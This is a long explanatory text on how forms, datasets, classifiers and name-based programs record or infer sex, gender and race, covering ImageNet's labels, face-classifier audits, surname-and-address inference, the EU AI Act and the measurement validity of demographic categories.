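Others think most forms should ask for gender identity. A bank or library deals with people as they live now and doesn't need to know their sex at birth. Asking for identity also spares transgender people from disclosing their history to every clerk. Nearly everyone gives the same answer whether asked about gender identity or sex at birth, so for most purposes the totals would hardly change.

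The totals would hardly change for large groups, but they can change a lot for small ones, as the example of violent offences shows. A medical screening programme that relies on identity will not invite Daniel, though asking patients which organs they have would solve that. It is harder to answer the objection that recording only identity hides many of the people it is supposed to respect. If a transgender woman ticks "female", researchers cannot distinguish her from other women in the data, so they cannot tell whether employers treat transgender women worse.

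### Recording both

Asking about both sex and gender lets analysts compare the answers and use whichever suits their purpose. Sullivan and the American panel both support this for research, though they disagree about much else. Some respondents still tick the wrong box, but a confirmation question and clearer wording can reduce these errors.

The more serious worry is privacy, because the answers about sex at birth and gender together reveal that someone is transgender. This does little harm in an anonymous survey, but in a personnel file anyone with access can see it. The National Academies accept that asking for sex at birth may be inappropriate in employee records or credit applications. They mention an alternative from New Zealand, which asks for a person's gender and then whether they consider themselves transgender. This avoids asking about sex at birth but discloses the same fact.

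As with race data, a later government may use these records differently. When the State Department changed its passport policy in January 2025, some Americans had already sent it birth certificates and court orders to update their passports under the old rules. The ACLU says the department began holding on to some of these documents within a day of the change. This risk is a reason to ask both questions in confidential surveys, where the answers are most useful, and to avoid recording both answers in files that carry a person's name unless the work requires it. Many of those files, including Florida's list of voters, could probably omit the box.

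## Machine-learning systems that assign gender and race

If Florida took the gender box off its voter form, anyone with the voter list could still use software to guess the missing answers. Some programs guess gender from a first name or a photograph, and others guess race. Developers choose the categories a program can return, and they usually need thousands of examples that people have already sorted into those categories. The categories for one very influential collection of photographs came from a dictionary.

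### ImageNet's labels for people

Computer scientists at Princeton and Stanford first presented ImageNet in 2009, as a collection of pictures for teaching software to recognise things. It grew to about 14 million images illustrating 21,841 nouns. Its makers recount in a later audit, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, how they put it together:

1. They took the nouns from WordNet, a database of English words that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so that a coffee table is a kind of table.
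2. They searched for each noun on several image search engines and in several languages. Only about a tenth of what such engines return shows the thing searched for.
3. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to look at the results for one noun at a time and click on the pictures that showed it.

WordNet tries to cover the whole language, so it includes nouns for kinds of people. ImageNet used 2,832 of them to label almost 1.2 million pictures. In their 2019 essay *Excavating AI*, the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen found that these labels included "Uzbek", "Zulu", "Mexican-American" and "White" alongside "cheerleader", "debtor", "kleptomaniac" and "loser", as well as racist and sexist slurs. ImageNet's makers had left out the words that WordNet marked as offensive, but WordNet had not marked them all.

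Yang and colleagues give two reasons why a worker could confirm from a photograph that a stranger was Bahamian. Search engines put the most distinctive pictures first, such as people in traditional Bahamian costume, and workers tend to say "yes" when asked whether a picture shows a given thing. A label can therefore fill up with stereotypes without anyone intending it.

Paglen and Crawford trained a classifier only on ImageNet's labels for people and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. Visitors uploaded a photograph of themselves and received one of these labels. In *ImageNet Roulette*, Paglen calls the project a provocation meant to show that classifying people this way is unscientific and can be very harmful.

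In "Excavating AI," Crawford and Paglen argue that a photograph cannot show whether someone is in debt or what academic rank they hold. ImageNet nonetheless had separate labels for assistant professors and associate professors. They also argue that training data has no neutral starting point, because deciding what pictures of people mean is already a form of politics, so deleting offensive words or balancing skin tones cannot repair it.

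### What the makers removed

In January 2019 pictures of people began to disappear from ImageNet's website, and that December its makers published an audit of the labels for people. Twelve graduate students read all 2,832 labels and flagged those that were offensive in themselves and those that could offend if misapplied, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. The team then paid online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily each remaining label brought a picture to mind, and advised against training software on labels that averaged less than 4.

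| Verdict | Labels | Images | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 | Slurs, "orphan", "Zen Buddhist" |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 | "Demographer", "vegetarian" |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 | "Gymnast", "beekeeper" |

Only about one label in eighteen passed both tests. But Yang and colleagues admit that the ratings did not quite measure what they wanted to know. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, presumably because people with daughters can easily picture one, although a daughter looks no different from any other girl or woman. Unfamiliar words scored low, presumably because people could not easily picture what they meant. "Cotter", an old word for a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36.

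Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier on 143 of the safe labels. It was right 63.8 per cent of the time on labels that were easy to picture and 53.0 per cent on the rest, a modest difference. One of its best results, 89 per cent, was for "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. Most pictures under that label showed old artefacts, some with no person in them. A classifier can therefore score well on a category even when the pictures do not illustrate it.

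In a statement printed by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removals but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would settle the deeper issues. The removals had little effect on practice. The filtered ImageNet came out in 2021, and in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) checked which version 65 models in a popular online library used. One used the filtered version, while 62, including some from 2023, used the 2011 labels or a Google or Microsoft copy with almost the same labels.

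Luccioni and Crawford found problems in the filtered version too. It kept the labels "friend" and "stranger", which depend on who is looking, and all its pictures of a "rapper" were of Black men. More than 25,000 pictures from the deleted labels remained under other labels, including some from "lover" that were now labelled "bosom".

### Whether anyone could fix the labels

Crawford extended the critique in her 2021 book *Atlas of AI*. The philosopher Nahum Brown thinks the book is unclear about whether the problem has a solution. Brown (2025), in *Ethics and AI Classification*, separates five arguments in it:

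1. The labels are bad, and careful people with enough money could write better ones.
2. The labels reflect prejudices in society, so they will improve only as society does.
3. Sorting people in the way one sorts objects treats them as things to use, so datasets should leave people out or find ways to respect them.
4. Classifying always exercises power, whatever the labels are.
5. Turning something into data takes it out of its context and reduces its qualities to quantities, which always distorts it.

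Only the first three of the five leave room for a remedy. Brown concludes that Crawford argues most forcefully for the fourth but never quite commits to it. He does not reject any of them, and he thinks her indecision helps readers see what is at stake.

It matters for the audit, though, which argument is right. If every way of labelling people distorts them and exercises power over them, the objection applies equally to ImageNet with or without the label "loser". Crawford and Paglen evidently do not believe that, since they welcomed the removals. Their view seems closer to Bowker and Star's, that every classification is political but some are much worse than others. Brown notes that Crawford also asks who gets to choose the labels. He thinks this question fits badly with Foucault's idea that power has no identifiable owner, but it does suggest a remedy, which is to change who chooses.

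The argument about what a photograph can show is stronger than any of the claims about power, because someone who sees nothing political in ImageNet can still accept it. The argument counts against the labels "debtor" and "stranger", but not against "trumpeter" if the person is holding a trumpet. Whether it counts against "female" depends on what the label is meant to record. A photograph shows fairly well how strangers will see Daniel, the transgender man whose documents disagree, but it does not show his sex at birth or what he would call himself.

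### The client's categories

Companies that need labelled pictures often pay an outside firm to produce them. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) examines who decides what the labels are, whereas earlier research had mostly blamed biased labels on the prejudices of the people who attach them. Miceli and her colleagues spent several weeks in 2019 at two such firms, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers and engineers elsewhere in the industry.

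In one job, workers at the Sofia firm labelled family snapshots and selfies for a company making facial recognition software for mobile phones. They received instructions by email to draw a box round each face and mark the person's sex as male or female, age in one of four bands, and "ethnicity" as Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican.

About 98 per cent of the firm's workers were refugees from the Middle East, and it is not obvious which category on that list most of them would have chosen for themselves. None of them seems to have raised this. Ali, who ran the project, told the researchers that the project was easy and that nobody had asked him any questions about it. When they asked how he could tell whether a woman was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around her eyes. The firm's founder said that when in doubt they asked the client, and that "we usually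 obey everything that they say".

A team in Buenos Aires had no such instructions when a possible client sent film of a petrol station and asked them to count the vehicles, using categories of their own choosing. They started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, and soon had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed a category. The freedom made them uneasy. Nati, who checked the quality of the work, said that they tried to think like the client and guess what it would value.

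Miceli and colleagues interpret this through Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power. Workers accept the client's labels as self-evident and accept that the client is the right person to choose them. The evidence that they accept the client's authority is good. The claim that they accept the labels as self-evident is open to the same doubt as Bourdieu's theory, since workers who find a label obvious may simply agree with it. The researchers also spoke to many of the Sofia workers in English too limited for long answers. Firms that pay by the picture also give workers little reason to stop and argue.

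Their practical proposal does not depend on the theory. They want every dataset to come with a record of whose product it was for, who wrote the categories, who settled disagreements, and who decided which labels were correct. A user of a face classifier could then find out, for example, that someone had chosen its seven ethnicity categories in an email.

### How software assigns a gender to a face

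A typical face classifier works in four steps:

1. It finds a face in the picture and cuts it out.
2. A neural network, a program whose internal numbers training has adjusted, turns the pixels into a long list of numbers that summarises the face.
3. From that list, the network calculates one score for each category it knows.
4. A formula converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, and the program reports the category with the highest one.

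The last step usually applies a formula called softmax, which raises the constant *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If a face scores 2.0 for female and 0.5 for male, the results are about 7.4 and 1.6, and the program reports "female, 82 per cent". Another face that fits neither category well might score −6.0 and −7.5. The program reports "female, 82 per cent" for this face too, because only the difference between the scores affects the answer, and the difference is again 1.5. The percentage compares the options with one another and cannot show that none of them fits.

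The categories a system can assign come from its training data. Crawford and Paglen describe UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 faces labeled by gender and race. Gender is coded as 0 for male and 1 for female, and race as 0 for White, 1 for Black, 2 for Asian, 3 for Indian and 4 for "Others". A program trained on these race labels must give Suryani one of the five numbers.

In a 2020 study, Morgan Scheuerman and colleagues examined how the makers of 92 face databases defined race and gender. Most of the databases gave no source for their definitions, though some of the racial schemes resemble census categories. Databases with race or gender labels rarely included an explanation of how the faces were labelled. Scheuerman and colleagues concluded that the makers presented race and gender as obvious and beyond dispute, which is also how the workers in Sofia regarded them.

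### Tests of face classifiers

The best-known test of these programs is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They wanted to know whether commercial gender classifiers worked equally well for everyone. About 80 per cent or more of the faces in the existing test sets were light-skinned, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

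Buolamwini and Gebru grouped the faces by skin type rather than race for two reasons. People whom a country counts as one race can look very different, and countries define races differently. A woman whom apartheid officials would have called coloured might be Black in the United States. A photograph can show skin type, at least roughly. Buolamwini and Gebru used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, and combined its six types into "lighter" and "darker".

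"Gender Shades" tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. None misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8 per cent for Microsoft, 34.5 for Face++ and 34.7 for IBM. Overall accuracy was around 90 per cent, which hid the difference between the groups.

Skin type is an imperfect substitute for race. A program could make many mistakes with Korean faces and few with Swedish ones, and a test that sorts faces only by skin type might miss the difference. *Gender Shades* made no claims about race as a social category, but later researchers have not always kept skin type and race separate. Yang and colleagues recorded skin colour in ImageNet as light, medium or dark, and say they used it to stand in for race because it is easier to see.

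The companies responded quickly. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test in 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women was 1.5 per cent for Microsoft, 4.1 for Face++ and 17.0 for IBM. Amazon's system, which the first test had not covered, misclassified 31.4 per cent of them. A published audit can improve a product when the fault is that it misclassifies people.

*Gender Shades* used two gender categories, as the products it tested did, and other researchers objected to the categories themselves. Os Keyes's 2018 review of 58 papers on automatic gender recognition found that 94.8 per cent treated gender as having only two values and 72.4 per cent treated it as unchanging. Keyes concluded that the field's idea of gender left out transgender people, and that they would bear most of the risk if anyone used the software for purposes such as controlling access to buildings.

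Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Jed Brubaker tested that worry in 2019. They collected 2,450 photographs from Instagram, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe their own gender, and ran them through services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft.

| Hashtag | Share the services labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Woman | 98.3% |
| Man | 97.6% |
| Trans woman | 87.3% |
| Trans man | 70.5% |
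| Agender, genderqueer, nonbinary | 0% |

No service could return any of those answers, so the zero was certain without an experiment, and better training data could not have raised it. The figures for transgender men and women are more informative, though people who announce their gender in a hashtag may not look like those who keep it private. Better training data might raise those figures, as it probably did for darker-skinned women.

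These tests no longer reflect the products on offer. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020. That year Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person" in its image-labelling service, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire its gender prediction. Amazon kept its gender prediction, with a note to customers that the result describes how a face looks and not the person's gender identity. The note specifies which meaning of "gender" the software is meant to record, but customers can still use the result for other purposes.

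### Sex from medical records

Software can also infer sex from text. Keyes discusses a case in *Discursive Harms*, an essay in the online magazine *Real Life*. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists wanted to know whether faulty medical devices harmed women more than men. The American regulator held the relevant reports but would not release patients' sex. The journalists and a Stanford computer scientist had people label a small batch of reports as male, female or unknown, then trained a program that labelled 340,000 patients with 96 per cent accuracy.

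The labels relied on clues in the text, so a patient whose report mentioned a prostate was labeled male, and one whose report mentioned a husband was labeled female. Keyes objects that in a dataset made this way, no man has a husband and no transgender person exists, and that anyone who reuses the program adopts its assumptions. Keyes also thinks patients should have had some part in the work.

The journalists were trying to expose harm to women, and the mistakes probably made little difference for that purpose, since few of the men in the reports would have had husbands. But the same data would be useless for asking whether gay men fare worse with a device, because the program would have recorded many of them as women. Keyes accepts that the question about women was important but objects to calling the problem of identifying patients' sex solved.

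### Guessing race from a name and address

Names are cheaper to work with than faces, and organisations have more of them. The usual American method, which combines a surname with a neighbourhood, is easier to follow with numbers. Take an invented man in an invented country:

| | White | Black | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with his surname | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of people in his neighbourhood | 30% | 60% | 10% |
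| Share of people in the country | 60% | 12% | 28% |
| Surname share × neighbourhood share ÷ country share | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Rescaled to add up to 100% | 16% | 82% | 2% |

His surname alone suggested that he was white, but adding his address changes the prediction to Black. If he moves to a neighbourhood that is 85 per cent white, 5 per cent Black and 10 per cent other groups, the same calculation gives an 84 per cent probability that he is white.

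The method assumes that once you know someone's race, their surname gives no further information about where they live. That fails when, for example, people with Nigerian surnames settle in one part of a city. A more common problem arises when an analyst replaces the percentages with a single most likely race. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) tested this on American scientific authors and found that cut-off points undercount Black authors and overcount white ones. Many Black Americans have surnames that are more common among white people, so a cut-off labels them all white.

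First names can help infer race, but the available tables have their own biases. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* reports that its table came from mortgage applications, where white and Asian people were over-represented, so the researchers had to rescale it. The paper adds that people may give one race to a mortgage lender and another to the census.

### Whom name programs get wrong

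In a 2023 study summarised in *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel 2026), Jeffrey Lockhart, Molly King and Christin Munsch surveyed people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals. They compared the gender and race that 19,924 respondents reported with the predictions of eight programs that infer gender or race from names. The gender programs made 3.5 times as many mistakes about women as about men, and even the best one misgendered 43 per cent of Chinese women. Every gender program misclassified all 139 nonbinary scholars because its only options were male and female. The race programs did worst with Black and Filipino scholars.

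Pipal and colleagues studied Chinese names written in Latin letters. This spelling drops the tones and characters, so a man's name and a woman's name can look the same. The researchers took 10,000 such names, deliberately including many ambiguous ones, from a record of about 30 million shareholders. A program that always chose the more common gender for each name would have been right for 79.7 per cent of the people, the highest accuracy possible from the spelling alone.

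*Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) inferred the gender of passengers in Washington from their first names. The guesses matched the gender that passengers stated in a survey 94 per cent of the time, but about 87 per cent of the time for Black and Asian names. The researchers considered keeping only names for which the program's confidence was at least 90 per cent, but decided against it because that would have removed mainly women and people of colour, whose journeys they wanted to understand.

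Systems that infer gender and ethnicity from names may not classify someone who has only one name. *Author Mentions in Science News Reveal Widespread Disparities Across Name-inferred Ethnicities* (2020) examined whether journalists mention some scientists less often than others. It recorded the ethnicity and gender of authors with single-word names as "Unknown", because its program needed at least an initial as well. The study would have left Suryani unclassified if she published under her real name, but would have assigned her an ethnicity if she published under the surname that Florida gave her.

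That study also offers the best defence of guessing from names. Journalists choosing whom to mention may judge by the name, as the Paris police judged by appearance, so what a name suggests matters more to that choice than how the scientist identifies. The defence does not cover counting Black scientists, because the count depends on who the scientists are rather than what their names suggest.

### Why people use guesses

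Most people who use these programs say they would prefer to ask people how they identify. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* calls self-identification the most valid measure of identity, but says nobody could survey every researcher in its database. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* makes the same point about historical records, whose authors may be dead.

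Companies have further reasons not to ask people their gender or race. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, note that American law in some fields forbids businesses to ask about certain traits but allows them to guess those traits to check for discrimination. Customers may also find the question suspicious, and a company that knows it treats groups unequally may be liable if it does nothing. Andrus and Villeneuve think, however, that guessing carries some of the greatest risks to accuracy and privacy, since people do not know they have been classified.

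The available programs then influence what researchers study. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) tested methods for making ranked lists fairer, and sorted people as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white and as men or women. It calls these categories problematic, but says it used them because the programs support no others. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) started from a census of computer science staff, some of them nonbinary, and had to match the programs' racial labels to its own categories by hand. A study of fairness can therefore leave out nonbinary people because the programs it uses were written without a category for them.

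### What language models do with names

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has no fixed list of categories. A researcher can give it a name and ask for the person's race in plain language. Pipal and colleagues cite recent tests in which these models matched people's self-reported race 75 to 85 per cent of the time and made fewer mistakes on non-white names than programs based on surname tables.

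A stricter test compared three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B) with seven older programs on 19,998 voters from North Carolina, whose voter file includes the race each person reported. The language models were small and cheap and had been out for at least a year, so stronger ones might do better.

Haiku labelled only half of the voters, and answered "Unknown" or declined to guess for the rest. It was right about 89.3 per cent of those it labelled, the highest figure of all, but it had labelled mostly the easy names. One of the older programs, pyethnicity, was right about 94.1 per cent when the researchers let it skip the same share of voters. Haiku labelled only a quarter of the Black voters and was right about 67.2 per cent of those, so it correctly identified 16.8 per cent of all the Black voters. A program that uses only surnames correctly identified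 16.7 per cent, and labelled 82 per cent of Black voters as white.

The wording of the request changed which voters got a label. Haiku labelled about 54 per cent of voters when given their full names, but only 31 per cent when the researchers added the voter's county, which should have made guessing easier. One version of the question brought refusals for 99 per cent of names. Requests that looked more like questions about an identifiable person brought more refusals. Developers train models to decline some questions about race, so these gaps partly reflect a company's policy on what its model should say. Governments now have such policies too, such as a 2025 American order against "woke AI" in federal agencies.

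The models also gave some answers outside the four races that Pipal and colleagues were scoring. Most of them were "Middle Eastern", and the researchers had to count them all as missing. The sample included 2,000 voters who had told North Carolina that they were American Indian, multiracial or "Other". None of the programs could return those answers, so the main accuracy figures exclude these voters.

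### When good guesses give bad statistics

Researchers usually want to learn about groups, and a program that labels most individuals correctly can still mislead them. In the North Carolina sample, 20.4 per cent of white voters and 73.3 per cent of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of about 53 percentage points. When Pipal and colleagues replaced the voters' own answers with each program's labels, the gap shrank by 36 to 65 per cent, depending on the program.

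This happens because, as in the example of the transgender unemployment rate, wrong labels mix the groups and make them look more alike. Using probabilities instead of single labels shrank the gap even more here, by 58 to 81 per cent.

Missing labels caused a different error. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, and Haiku's labels overstated this difference by 6 years. The Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" had an average age of 55, compared with 50 for all Black voters, so those it did label were younger as a group than Black voters overall. Correcting the labels it did give would not have fixed this.

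BIRDiE, a method other researchers published in 2025, did much better on party registration. It estimates race and the outcome together, so a voter's being a Democrat also counts as evidence about her race. Its estimates of the gap were within 3 points of the truth, and the best was about 1 point off. But it assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, names are unrelated to party, which the researchers could test only in part. It also produces statistics about groups, so nobody should use it to decide which race to write beside Suryani's name.

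It may be sensible to use these programs only for estimates about groups. With the right method, a regulator can usefully estimate whether a lender treats Black applicants worse, even if many of the individual guesses are wrong. The method can't correct a wrong guess when someone uses it to decide how to treat a particular applicant.

### What European law forbids

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale and use of systems that sort individual people by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data means measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as the shape of a face or the sound of a voice. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

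The ban leaves out a good deal:

- **Gender.** Sex and gender are not on the list, so the ban does not cover a camera that labels shoppers male or female. Another article requires whoever runs such a system to tell the people it observes.
- **Names.** A name is not a biometric measurement, so guessing race from a surname and an address falls outside the ban, although data protection law restricts it separately.
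- **Datasets.** The ban does not cover labelling or filtering biometric data that someone has acquired lawfully.
- **Police.** It does not cover sorting biometric data for law enforcement.
- **Minor features.** The Act's definition excludes sorting that is a necessary part of some other service, such as a shopping app that has to detect a face to show how a pair of glasses would look on it.

The exemption for datasets helps people who want to repeat a study like *Gender Shades*, since they can use software to check whether a large collection has too few dark-skinned faces. It also lets a company compile another dataset like UTKFace, which sorts faces into five races and two genders, as long as it obtained the pictures lawfully.

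The omission of gender is harder to explain. Keyes and Scheuerman had documented by 2019 that these programs misclassify transgender people, and campaigners asked for a ban on gender recognition while the Act was being prepared. A defender of the law could say that a wrong guess about gender usually does less damage than a list of people by religion or ethnicity, which European governments have used for persecution within living memory. That is a reason to treat race more strictly, but stricter rules on race do not help Daniel if a gate at a women-only or men-only facility relies on a camera's guess about gender.

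## What makes a category valid

A camera's guess about Daniel's gender would be a reasonable way to study how strangers see him, but a bad way to decide whether to let him through a gate. The two uses differ in construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept its users want to capture. Accuracy cannot explain the difference, because the guess is the same in both cases.

### Constructs and stand-ins

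Researchers often want to measure something nobody can observe directly, such as how effective a teacher is. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call this a construct. To measure a construct, researchers have to operationalise it, which means choosing things they can observe and a rule for turning those into a score or label. Jacobs and Wallach think computer scientists often confuse the score with the construct, and that this causes a good deal of unfair software.

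For example, many American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The construct is how much care a patient needs, and the software uses the patient's expected costs as a stand-in. Black patients often have less access to care, so they cost less than equally ill white patients, and predicting costs more accurately would not fix this. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18 per cent of the patients one such tool picked were Black.

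Race is harder to measure than need because people disagree about what race is. Hardimon would look for ancestry and visible features, while Haslanger would look for a position in a hierarchy. Some social scientists hold that nobody can measure a construct until everyone agrees on what it is. Jacobs and Wallach think that is impractical, and ask only that researchers state which understanding of the construct they are using.

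### Testing a race column

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results for similar inputs, and the usual check is to measure the same people twice. Many American school districts rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. One such system gave Tim Clifford, who had taught in New York for 26 years, a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, a change too large to reflect his teaching.

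By this test, the race that interviewers recorded in Saperstein and Penner's survey was unreliable for the fifth of people whose record changed. But accurate results can also differ when the thing being measured changes. Jacobs and Wallach note that adults get shorter as they age, so a good ruler should give different heights at thirty and eighty. If a woman begins to identify as American Indian at fifty, both of her census answers may be correct records of her identity, though at least one must be wrong or incomplete as a record of her ancestry.

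Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity. The table applies them to a race column that holds one code per person, like the one in Florida's voter file.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | Applied to the race column |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A file that listed no Hispanic voters in Miami would fail. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else, with the right structure? | One code per person cannot show which races a multiracial person belongs to. |
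| Convergent | Does it agree with other good measures of the same construct? | In some health studies, people's own answers differ from their medical records. |
| Discriminant | Does it accidentally pick up something else? | If interviewers are less likely to see poor people as white, the column partly records poverty. |
| Predictive | Does it predict things it should be related to? | In a segregated city, it should help to predict where people live. |
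| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded claims about the construct? | If other evidence shows that employers prefer white applicants, the column should show a gap in hiring. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | In 1942 the American army used census tables to plan the removal of Japanese Americans. |

Validity is a matter of degree, so a column can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. Agreement between measures is especially easy to misread. Jacobs and Wallach warn that checking a measure against others with the same flaw gives false confidence. For example, a hospital file may match a death certificate only because a clerk copied one from the other.

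### What recording errors do to a gap

Wrong labels make groups look more alike, as they did with the North Carolina voters. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to an employer, who selects 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B, a gap of 20 percentage points. If a clerk records a random 10 per cent of each group as members of the other, the recorded selection rates become 58 and 42 per cent, and the gap shrinks to 16 points.

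1. The 1,000 people recorded as A are 900 from A and 100 from B. The employer selected 540 of the former and 40 of the latter, which makes 58 per cent.
2. The 1,000 people recorded as B are 900 from B and 100 from A. The employer selected 360 and 60 of them, which makes 42 per cent.
3. The measured gap is 16 points.

For two groups of equal size, with an error rate of *e* in each direction:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2*e*)

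The measured gap here is 20 × 0.8, or 16. With an error rate of 25 per cent, it would be half the true gap. At 50 per cent it would be zero, because the clerk's labels would be no more accurate than coin tosses. A regulator who knows the error rate can recover the true gap by dividing 16 by 0.8.

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues prove a more general version in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019), in which the measured gap is the true gap × (1 − α − β), where α is the share of people recorded as A who really belong to B, and β is the share recorded as B who really belong to A. In the example both are 10 per cent.

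Suppose the clerk again makes 200 mistakes, but this time always by recording members of B as A. A sixth of the 1,200 people recorded as A now belong to B, so A's rate falls to 56.7 per cent. B's rate stays at 40 because everyone still recorded as B belongs there. The gap is 16.7 points, close to what it was before, but B has lost a fifth of its members in the statistics, which would matter a lot if a government shared out money by headcount.

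Differences in group size can matter more. If A has 9,000 applicants and B has 1,000, and a clerk records 200 members of B as A, the gap narrows only from 20 points to 19.6. If the clerk instead records one in twenty members of A as B, nearly a third of the people in B's column belong to A, and the gap falls to 13.8 points.

Errors like these hide differences, but errors that depend on the outcome can create a false one. Suppose the employer selects exactly half of each group of 1,000, and the clerk records a tenth of B's successful applicants as A. The recorded rates are then 52.4 and 47.4 per cent, a gap of 5 points where there was none. If Saperstein and Penner are right that success makes people look whiter, interviewers would make errors of this kind.

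Attempts to correct unfairness can also make it worse when the recorded categories are wrong. *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) describes a simulation in which about 40 per cent of the people recorded as minority members and about 10 per cent of those recorded as majority members were misclassified. When selection methods ignored these errors, tightening the fairness rules increased the real disparity, whereas methods that allowed for the errors reduced it.

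Lamy and colleagues point out that the arithmetic could also protect people. An office that holds data on race could change some entries at random before releasing the file, and publish how often it did so. Readers could not be sure of any one person's race. Researchers could still estimate the gap between groups, but they would need data on more people to do it reliably.

All these calculations assume that each person has a correct group, which the clerk sometimes gets wrong. They don't help with Suryani, whose form offered her four defensible answers.

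### Different purposes, different measures

Hanna and colleagues argue that "race" is several variables, and that researchers should choose the one that fits the outcome they are studying. If Suryani wants to know whether a shop's security guard follows her because of her race, the relevant variable is the race he sees. A landlord on the telephone judges her race by her voice and name, so a study of housing discrimination may need the race that people infer from those. Researchers can also ask her what race she thinks strangers take her for, which Hanna and colleagues call reflected race. It suits studies of whether people feel discriminated against.

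For questions about Suryani's friendships, politics or community, her own description is the best measure, and "Javanese and Black" is more informative than code 3. Sometimes a more direct question is better still. A clinic deciding which languages to print its leaflets in should ask about language, since Suryani might call herself Javanese and speak only English.

A category that suits one medical question may not suit another. Researchers who want to know whether discrimination makes Black Americans ill need a social measure of race, because the suspected cause is social. But a doctor who wants to know whether a patient carries the sickle-cell gene should order a blood test. The gene is common in parts of Africa, India and the Mediterranean and rare elsewhere, so even without a test, the patient's ancestry would be a better guide than a box marked "Black". Hanna and colleagues report that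 genetics researchers have warned against using racial categories to describe genetic variation.

The choice of measure can change a study's results. Junia Howell and Michael Emerson compared how well five measures of race predicted inequality in the United States, and each gave different results. Self-reported race, grouped into five categories, explained the most variation in income, housing and health. Broad categories can therefore be good measures of inequality between large groups, but a study of how guards treat strangers would still need to record the race that guards perceive. Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting several measures where possible, though this means collecting more private information about each person.

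### Changing only a person's sex

Many tests for discrimination compare what happened to a woman with what would have happened if she had been a man and everything else had stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, doubt that this comparison makes sense.

The main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments with few places relative to applicants. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed a widely used way of drawing causes as diagrams, drew an arrow from sex directly to admission and a second path from sex through choice of department to admission. He treated the direct arrow as discrimination. Measuring it means changing the applicants'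 sex in the model while holding their department fixed.

This works only if the model is modular, which means that one can change one link without altering the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex does not fit such a model:

1. As a social category, sex includes expectations about which subjects and careers suit people.
2. These expectations are part of what makes up the category. They are not separate effects of it, just as hydrogen and oxygen make up water and do not cause it.
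3. Changing the link between sex and subject therefore changes what sex means, so the model no longer describes the category that exists in our world.

They compare this to estimating the effect of being Catholic while holding Mass and belief in the Pope's authority fixed. One Catholic can skip Mass and still be Catholic, but if all Catholics went to Saturday services at a synagogue instead, "Catholic" would mean something else.

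Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also compare sex discrimination with discrimination based on earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational, and perhaps unkind, but little else in anyone's life depends on earlobes. Sex discrimination is a different kind of wrong because sex affects so much else in people's lives. They conclude that a model which separates sex from those effects has removed what makes the discrimination wrong.

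Experiments do seem able to detect discrimination. In a well-known American study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more calls for interview. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not reject such tests, but their later article *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* argues that every test relies on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, and that researchers rarely acknowledge either.

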